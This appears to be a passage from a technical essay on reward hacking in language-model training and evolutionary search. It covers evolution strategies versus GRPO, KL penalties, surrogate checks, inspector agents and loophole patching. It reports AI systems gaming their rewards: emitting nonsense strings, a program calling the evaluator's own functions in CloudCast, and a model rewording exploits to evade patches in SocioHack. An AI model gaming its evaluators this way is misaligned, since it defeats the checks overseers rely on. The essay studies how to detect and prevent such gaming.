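Qiu and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested evolution strategies on a reward that was easy to game. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to give short answers. They stored a short correct answer to each prompt, such as "No", and penalised the model by the difference in length between its answer and the stored one. The reward depended only on length, so "ab" would score as well as "No", and which one the model learned depended on the search method.

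The researchers compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a widely used policy gradient method. In most of the GRPO settings they added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward by β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. They ran each setting four times, for 1,000 iterations each. The table gives averages and standard deviations for the settings with an average reward above 0.85, where 1 is a perfect reward and 0 means a difference of 2,000 characters.

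| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Gamed the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Sometimes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Sometimes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| Evolution strategies, noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| Evolution strategies, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

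With a weak penalty or none, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies never did, even though they had no penalty and reached about the same reward, so weaker optimisation alone doesn't explain the difference.

The figures in the first two rows exclude the models that gamed the reward, and Qiu and colleagues don't say how many there were. With only four runs per setting, the experiment could also have missed gaming in the other rows by chance. It used one model, two training prompts and eight test prompts. Neither method pushed the proxy close to its limit. A reward of 0.889 means answers still differed from the target length by about 220 characters on average, so stronger optimisation might have exposed exploits that evolution strategies also find.

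Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies are less prone to reward gaming because a gamed solution usually has few other high-scoring models near it. They present the role of blurring as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

Another possible explanation is how the two methods generate answers. GRPO samples each word at random, so a nonsense answer that the model gives once in 1,000 attempts will eventually appear and be rewarded. In Qiu and colleagues' version of evolution strategies, each copy of the model always picks the most probable next word, so an answer that rare won't appear or be rewarded unless the noise makes it the most probable one. Repeating the experiment with evolution strategies that sample their answers would help separate the two explanations.

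### Later comparisons

Later studies compared the two methods on tasks with checkable answers. These studies measured accuracy and whether a model forgets its other abilities, so they don't settle whether evolution strategies resist gaming. However, their results cast doubt on the idea that evolution strategies generally keep a model closer to where it started.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO did better than evolution strategies in seven of eight combinations of model and task, usually by a few percentage points. They also trained a model on arithmetic puzzles and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The score stayed stable with GRPO, but with evolution strategies it fell by about 10 per cent from its best level and kept falling after the model had stopped improving at the puzzles.

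Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model on four tasks, one after another. On the first task, evolution strategies changed the model's answers slightly less than GRPO did (a KL divergence of 0.21, compared with 0.38 for GRPO), which is broadly consistent with Qiu and colleagues' result. But when they then trained the model on mathematics, its answers to chemistry questions shifted by 0.62 with evolution strategies and 0.01 with GRPO.

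Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space barely affect the score, so nothing stops noise from accumulating there. After T steps in a model with d parameters, the walk's length should be about α·√(d·T/N), which is about 87 for their settings and 4 billion parameters. The actual change after the first task had a length of 87.3, compared with 1.0 for GRPO.

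Large changes to the parameters don't always do damage. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that evolution strategies moved the parameters of four models more than 40 times as far as GRPO did. It attributes the performance gains to a small share of those changes, and reports that the model need not forget its other abilities. Forgetting probably depends on the model and the length of training. A designer who uses evolution strategies should test the model on tasks outside its training, because a model that hasn't gamed its reward may still have changed in other ways.

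### What a KL penalty does to the landscape

A KL penalty lowers the score of each policy in proportion to its distance from the starting model, so a distant peak must be higher to be worth reaching. For a single prompt, the policy with the best penalised score gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the answer's probability under the starting model and r(y) is its reward.

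Suppose an exploit scores 1 point more than every other answer, and the starting model gives it once in a million attempts. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the best penalised policy gives the exploit about 2 per cent of the time. With β = 0.05, it does so 99.8 per cent of the time. A strong enough penalty can therefore keep a rare exploit rare, but halving that penalty can remove nearly all the protection.

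If the starting model already gives the exploit once in ten attempts, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 gives it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Even with β = 1, the exploit's share rises from 10 to 23 per cent. No KL penalty can push the highest-scoring answer below its starting probability. Wahi makes the general point that distance from the starting model can, under certain conditions, limit how far proxy and goal diverge, but that we cannot tell from distance alone which method is more vulnerable, because a small change may be enough to concentrate a model's answers on a nearby exploit.

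Training can amplify a common exploit quickly. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a faulty checker accepted 69.5 per cent of a model's answers at the start, but 30.5 per cent were correct. After GRPO training on just 320 sampled answers, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. The same happened in all five runs.

The three-answer example, where the rare third answer is the exploit, shows how much the search method matters when the proxy stays the same.

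| Method | Chance of the third answer | Expected goal value |
|---|---|---|
| Single unselected answer | 2% | 0.743 |
| Best of 4 | 8% | 0.844 |
| Best of 100 | 87% | 0.466 |
| Best policy with a KL penalty, β = 0.02 | 10% | 0.850 |
| Best policy with no penalty | 100% | 0.400 |

The penalty works well here because the exploit's lead over the first answer is only 0.02. If the lead were 1, the best policy with β = 0.02 would give the third answer almost every time, while the best-of-n results would not change. So a KL penalty is better suited to many small errors in the reward than to a few very large ones.

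The KL penalty also holds back good solutions that are far from the starting model, because it penalises a correct answer with a probability of one in a million exactly as much as an exploit with that probability. Like early stopping, it can therefore prevent real improvements. This trade-off depends on the measure of distance. Moving a model entirely to a one-in-a-million answer adds 13.8 to its KL divergence but about a million to the χ² distance in Liu and colleagues' worst-case formula, so a χ² penalty is much stricter about rare answers, good or bad.

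Another option is to limit the direction of training instead of its distance. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the main direction of the parameter updates changed much more in runs that gamed the reward than in clean runs. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, they restricted updates to directions taken from a clean reference, which delayed the use of shortcuts and better preserved task performance. However, the method needs a trustworthy reference, and a delay may not be enough for a long training run.

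### Matching the method to the exploit

A designer who is confident that the highest-scoring behaviour is good can use a method that explores widely. If the score may contain exploits, it is safer to start with a method that stays close to known behaviour and to explore more only when the search stalls.

In the table below, an exploit is near if the search can reach it in a few small steps or the starting model already produces it fairly often. It is broad if slightly altered versions of it still score well. The entries for policy gradient and evolution strategies are based partly on the small experiments above, and the others are mostly inferences from how the methods work.

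| Exploit | Methods that tend to find it | Methods that tend to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Near and broad | Almost any method that follows the score, including evolution strategies and policy gradient with a moderate KL penalty | None that can be relied on |
| Near and narrow | Hill climbing, best-of-n, and policy gradient with a weak KL penalty or none | Evolution strategies |
| Far and broad | Novelty search, quality-diversity search, frequency fitness assignment, and evolution strategies with enough noise | Hill climbing, and policy gradient with a strong KL penalty |
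| Far and narrow | Novelty search if the behaviour is unusual, frequency fitness assignment if the score is rare, and best-of-n with very many samples | Hill climbing, evolution strategies, and policy gradient with a strong KL penalty |

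## Checking the score while the search runs

Even if a designer compares the reward with the goal, measures its landscape and chooses a cautious search method, the search may still find an unexpected exploit. The remaining protection is to keep comparing the score with a more reliable measure during the run. Engineers have long had to do this because their simulations are slow. Simulating the airflow around a turbine blade once can take hours, and an evolutionary search needs hundreds of simulations, so engineers fit a surrogate model, such as a small neural network, to the simulations they have already run. The search then uses the surrogate's predictions as its score. The surrogate is a proxy, but engineers can still check any candidate by simulating it.

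### False optima

In *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, Jin defines a false optimum as an optimum of the surrogate that is not an optimum of the original function. Suppose a design has one adjustable dimension x, between 0 and 10, and its true value is 6x − x², which peaks at 9 when x is 3. An engineer simulates the design at x = 0, 1 and 2, gets values of 0, 5 and 8, and fits the best straight line to them. The line is wrong by at most 0.67 at these points, but a search that maximises its prediction goes to x = 10, where the line predicts about 40 and the true value is −40.

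The line was accurate where the engineer had data, but the search left that region because the predictions were higher outside it. Any search for high predictions favours places where the surrogate overestimates, and where there is no data, nothing corrects those overestimates.

Jin and Sendhoff's patent application *Approximate fitness functions* (2002) shows a search converging on a false minimum. They used the Ackley function, a test landscape with many local minima, where lower values are better and the best is 0 at (0, 0). As a surrogate for the function, they trained a neural network on 600 points from an earlier evolutionary run. The search converged on a false minimum in the network near (1, −4), where the true value is about 8.8. Adding 150 random points removed the false minimum. But on a 12-dimensional version, adding 450 random points to 1,000 others was not enough, although the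 network fitted its training data well. A good fit to existing data is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate is safe to optimise.

### Evolution control

Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) proposed evolution control, which means continuing to use the true function for part of the search. The engineer can use that function to score some individuals in each generation or every individual in some generations.

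Jin and Sendhoff tested the first option on the 12-dimensional Ackley function, with 12 children in each generation. When they picked the children to check at random, the search converged correctly only if they checked at least nine. Checking the children that the surrogate ranked highest worked much better, probably because these are the most likely to be overrated and to become parents. When they also retrained the surrogate on the new results, two checks per generation were enough to make the reported best score correct, but finding a good solution took about six. So detecting that a score is wrong may take far fewer checks than guiding the search to a good solution.

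For whole generations, they adjust the frequency of checks to the observed error:

1. Train the surrogate on the available data, and divide the run into cycles of λ generations.
2. In each cycle, score η whole generations with the true function, including the last one, and score the others with the surrogate.
3. At the end of the cycle, calculate the error E from the squared differences between the surrogate's predictions and the true scores.
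4. Set η for the next cycle to η_min + (E/E_max)·(η_max − η_min), rounded down, where E_max is the largest error the engineer will allow.
5. Retrain the surrogate, giving most weight to data from the region where the search is likely to go next.

The printed formula rounds only E/E_max, which would make η jump between its two limits. The schedule below rounds the whole product instead. It uses invented error values, cycles of ten generations, 12 candidates per generation, and limits of 1 and 9 for η.

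| Cycle | Generations checked | True evaluations | E/E_max at the end | Generations to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60 | 0.80 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 84 | 0.45 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 48 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 0.60 | 5 |

The four cycles need 204 true evaluations instead of 480, but the rule reacts one cycle late. In cycle 4 the search moved to a region where the surrogate predicted badly, yet nine of the ten generations still relied on the surrogate. Jin and Sendhoff advise against long cycles because the error estimate comes from the previous cycle. An exploit can take over a population of 1,000 in about 13 generations, so it may displace everything else between checks if they are far apart.

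Jin and Sendhoff used the method to design a turbine blade. A run with surrogates made 874 calls to the airflow simulator over 185 generations and ended with a pressure loss of 0.110. A run without surrogates, given about the same number of calls, ended at 0.113. The surrogate run had converged by about generation 120, so they estimated that surrogates saved over 30 per cent of the computing time. They describe only one run of each kind, so the difference in pressure loss means little.

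*Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Algorithm for Wrapper Feature Selection* (Altarabichi, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler rule. Its algorithm chooses which columns of a data set a learning program should use. The surrogate is the same program trained on only some of the rows. Every few generations, the algorithm scores the current best candidate using all the rows. It keeps the surrogate while this true score is improving, and otherwise switches to one trained on more rows.

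### How accurate a surrogate has to be

In *Evolutionary Approaches to Expensive Optimisation*, Bhattacharya (2013) found no firm basis for choosing between these methods of control. In *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025) looked for one by building an artificial surrogate whose accuracy they could set. The surrogate compares two candidates using the true function, then reverses the answer with a fixed probability. Its answers are random at an accuracy of 0.5 and always right at 1.

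The experiments compared three strategies on six test functions, each in 10 and 30 dimensions, with 2,000 true evaluations per run and 21 runs per setting.

| Strategy | What the true function scores | Recommended accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individual-based | The 20 candidates that the surrogate ranks highest in each generation | 0.50 to 0.56 |
| Generation-based | One candidate after every 30 generations | 0.57 to 0.99 |
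| Pre-selection | Every child that the surrogate predicts will beat its parent | 1 |

The boundaries are only rough. Even with a perfect surrogate, pre-selection beat the generation-based strategy on only three of the six functions in 30 dimensions. The other two strategies gained little from accuracy above about 0.7 or 0.8, and sometimes did better at 0.9 than at 1. Hanawa and colleagues suggest that the surrogate's occasional mistakes helped by keeping the population varied.

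Checking only one candidate every 30 generations, as recommended, is risky for a designer worried about exploits. The artificial surrogate's errors are random and equally likely everywhere, so no candidate reliably benefits from them and the search has nothing to exploit. A real surrogate makes the same mistake every time it scores the same candidate. In the earlier three-answer example, the proxy correctly ranks 92 per cent of the pairs of different answers that the model produces, yet best-of-100 sampling returns the exploit 87 per cent of the time. That accuracy is well within the range where the table recommends the fewest checks.

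Pre-selection looks safer against systematic errors, because a child replaces its parent only if the true function scores it higher. A false optimum can therefore waste evaluations but cannot enter the population. However, the surrogate may reject good children before the true function evaluates them.

### When the true function is a person

In training from human feedback, the reward model is a surrogate for people's judgements. Training moves the language model towards answers unlike the ones people originally rated, much as the search in the one-dimensional example left the region with data. The equivalent of evolution control would be to have people rate a sample of the language model's current answers, measure how far the reward model's scores differ from those ratings, retrain the reward model and continue. The Ackley results suggest rating the highest-scoring answers first, though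 this is an inference from small numerical problems. The comparison also fails in two ways.

One problem is the amount of human work that checking requires. Jin and Sendhoff advise checking more than half of all generations if the surrogate may have a false global optimum. In a training run that samples 100,000 answers, checking the same share would take over 50,000 human judgements. Jin also notes that people who act as the fitness function tire easily.

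People also make mistakes. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, had two people judge whether a model's strategy exploited the loophole that a given rule change had closed. The two judges agreed on 83 of 100 cases. If both were equally reliable and erred independently, each was wrong about 9 per cent of the time. Independent errors are manageable because a second or third opinion catches many of them.

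Errors that the reward model and the human judge share are worse. The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera, for example, fooled the people who were supposed to supply the true score. When an answer misleads the model and the judge in the same way, the measured error is zero, so an adaptive rule checks less often just when the judge has stopped being useful.

Engineers have a milder form of this problem when they use an airflow simulation in place of a wind-tunnel test, and they can check a few of the simulated designs in the tunnel. The equivalent for human judgement would be to give a few answers to someone with much more time, better tools or relevant expertise, and compare their verdicts with the ordinary ratings.

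### Inspecting programs as they appear

In program search, a second language model can read the code behind a high score. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) presents Vesper, a system that includes this check while coding agents repeatedly improve programs. Vesper's second agent inspects each candidate after scoring, unlike the critique agent that checks the set-up before AlphaEvolve runs. If it flags a program as exploiting the scoring function, Vesper does not use that program as a parent for new ones.

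The test problem was to place 26 circles in a unit square without overlap and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best known sums are about 2.636. Each setting had two runs with a fixed budget of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. The table shows the settings in which agents could not consult a database of earlier attempts.

| Model writing the programs | Inspection | Programs per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
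|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | | 2.63586 |

When agents could consult the database, the inspector flagged a larger share of the stronger model's programs, 16.6 per cent. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit the scoring function more often. That conclusion rests on only two models, but the runs without inspection are consistent with it. In those runs, the stronger model produced scores above 10 billion, while the weaker one never produced an impossible score.

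Ishibashi and colleagues also say that inspection improved the stronger model's results, but their figures don't support this. The best score in the table was the same with and without inspection, and it was slightly lower with inspection when agents could use the database. For the uninspected runs, they ignored scores above 3 when they reported the best result. The search still found excellent valid programs, perhaps because it took three in ten parents from the lower-scoring part of the population. With inspection, the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs because the second agent used part of the budget.

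Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often the flags were right. The inspector ran on the weaker model, which may miss subtle exploits by the stronger one. There is reason for caution about such inspectors, because when Liu and colleagues asked a trained model to assess loopholes it had found itself, it recognised only 37 per cent of them as exploits.

### Score ceilings

The limit of 3 in the circle problem is safe because no valid packing can reach it. The circles' total area can't exceed the area of the square, which is 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are the same size, and for 26 circles that sum is √(26/π), or about 2.88. A program that scores more than this has exploited the scoring code, so a designer can reject it without reading it.

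Most tasks have no such proof. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) had language models write programs for CloudCast, a task about moving data between cloud providers cheaply. The score is 1/(1 + cost), with the cost in dollars. The best honest programs scored about 0.01, a cost of about $99. Some programs by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher, typically above 0.015, a cost below about $66. One of these searched the running process for the evaluator's functions, which would not be there in real use, and tried to use them to test several solutions and return the cheapest.

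The researchers discovered this by reading programs, then excluded all scores above 0.015 from their results. A designer could use the same limit during a run to flag suspect scores.

Such a ceiling would also exclude a real breakthrough, because it reflects only what legitimate programs had achieved so far. A legitimate method that cut the cost by just over a third would score above 0.015, and an automatic filter would discard it even though it was the most valuable result of the search. The ceiling would also miss a program that exploits the scoring to reach 0.0099.

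A ceiling based on past results should therefore trigger inspection, not rejection. The search could keep the candidate from becoming a parent while someone tests it under conditions that distinguish the two explanations. For CloudCast, the test would run the program where it can't reach the evaluator's functions, and only a legitimate program would keep its score. A similar check showed that the suspiciously short multiplexer programs were legitimate.

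### Patching loopholes and resuming

The obvious response when a check finds an exploit is to forbid it and let the search continue. Liu and colleagues tested this with SocioHack, 72 simulated environments in which a language model proposes strategies under given rules. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations, such as those on drug patents or airline tickets, and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. A second language model simulated the consequences of each strategy and scored them. Nobody told the first model in training to look for loopholes.

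After each round of reinforcement learning, the system wrote patches for the successful exploits and added them to the rules. Strategies that violated a patch earned no reward. Over ten rounds, the model found loopholes corresponding to 61 per cent of the real amendments. Sampling the untrained model with the same budget found 54 per cent, which means many of the exploits were easy to find without training.

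This may explain why a KL penalty made almost no difference, since the penalty can't remove exploits that the starting model already produces fairly often. In three environments, the model found 70 per cent of the loopholes on average without a KL penalty and 67 to 73 per cent with one. Multiplying the environments' own penalties for bad outcomes by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

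The researchers then extended training to 100 rounds in five environments.

| Environment | Loopholes found | Round with the highest score (from 0) | Pass rate in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that patching did not converge, because the model kept finding loopholes throughout the 100 rounds. Scores did fall after their peaks, so patching seems to have reduced the gains from exploitation without ending it.

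The final pass rates of zero are harder to interpret. The patches may have blocked every exploit the model could still produce, but they may also have blocked legitimate strategies, or training may have left the model writing invalid ones. One round isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and under any of them, a system in which nothing passes doesn't provide useful strategies.

Many patches failed because they banned the visible form of an exploit but left the reward for it in place. In the drug-patent and credit-card environments, the model kept the same scheme and reworded it to comply. Retraining a surrogate can do more than such a patch, because a new data point also changes the predictions for similar candidates. The closest equivalent for a written reward is to change which behaviour earns a high score. In CloudCast, banning the names of the evaluator's functions would block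 only the visible form of the exploit, while running the evaluator in a separate process would remove the opportunity for it.

These environments are simulations, and a language model decided which strategies matched which amendments, although it agreed with the human verdict in 93 of 100 cases. The experiment is good evidence that repeated patching can fail, but it doesn't establish how often patching would fail for other rewards.

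### When to stop a run

A common stopping rule uses only the score. Sakarvadia and colleagues use one to end the first stage of a CloudCast search, in which the language model makes many independent changes to one starting program. When the best score has not improved by 0.0002 within 10 per cent of the budget, they use the rest of the budget to refine the best programs found so far. Such a rule ends a stalled stage, but it can't detect gaming, because it treats score improvements from an exploit as progress. Checking for the signs below requires an independent check as well as the score. The signs are inferences from the cases above, and nobody has tested them as a set.

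| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The score keeps rising, but the true scores of the top candidates are flat or falling | Stop and retrain or replace the proxy |
| The gap between predicted and true scores grows even after retraining | Stop, because the surrogate can't keep up with the search |
| A score exceeds a proven limit | Stop and repair the scoring code |
| A score is possible but far above all earlier ones | Pause, hold the candidate back and test it |
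| A patched exploit returns in a different form | Stop and change what the reward pays for |
| Almost no candidates pass the checks | Stop and find out whether the patches also block good solutions |
| Judges disagree more about top-scoring candidates than about ordinary ones | Pause and get a better-informed judgement |

A designer should fix the thresholds before the run, when nobody has a record score to defend. Sakarvadia and colleagues chose theirs by looking at finished curves, but suggest that in future a subject expert set them in advance. The designer should also save the population or model at every check, so that after a confirmed exploit the run can restart from the last version that passed. Repairing the score doesn't remove what the search has already copied or the model has already learned.
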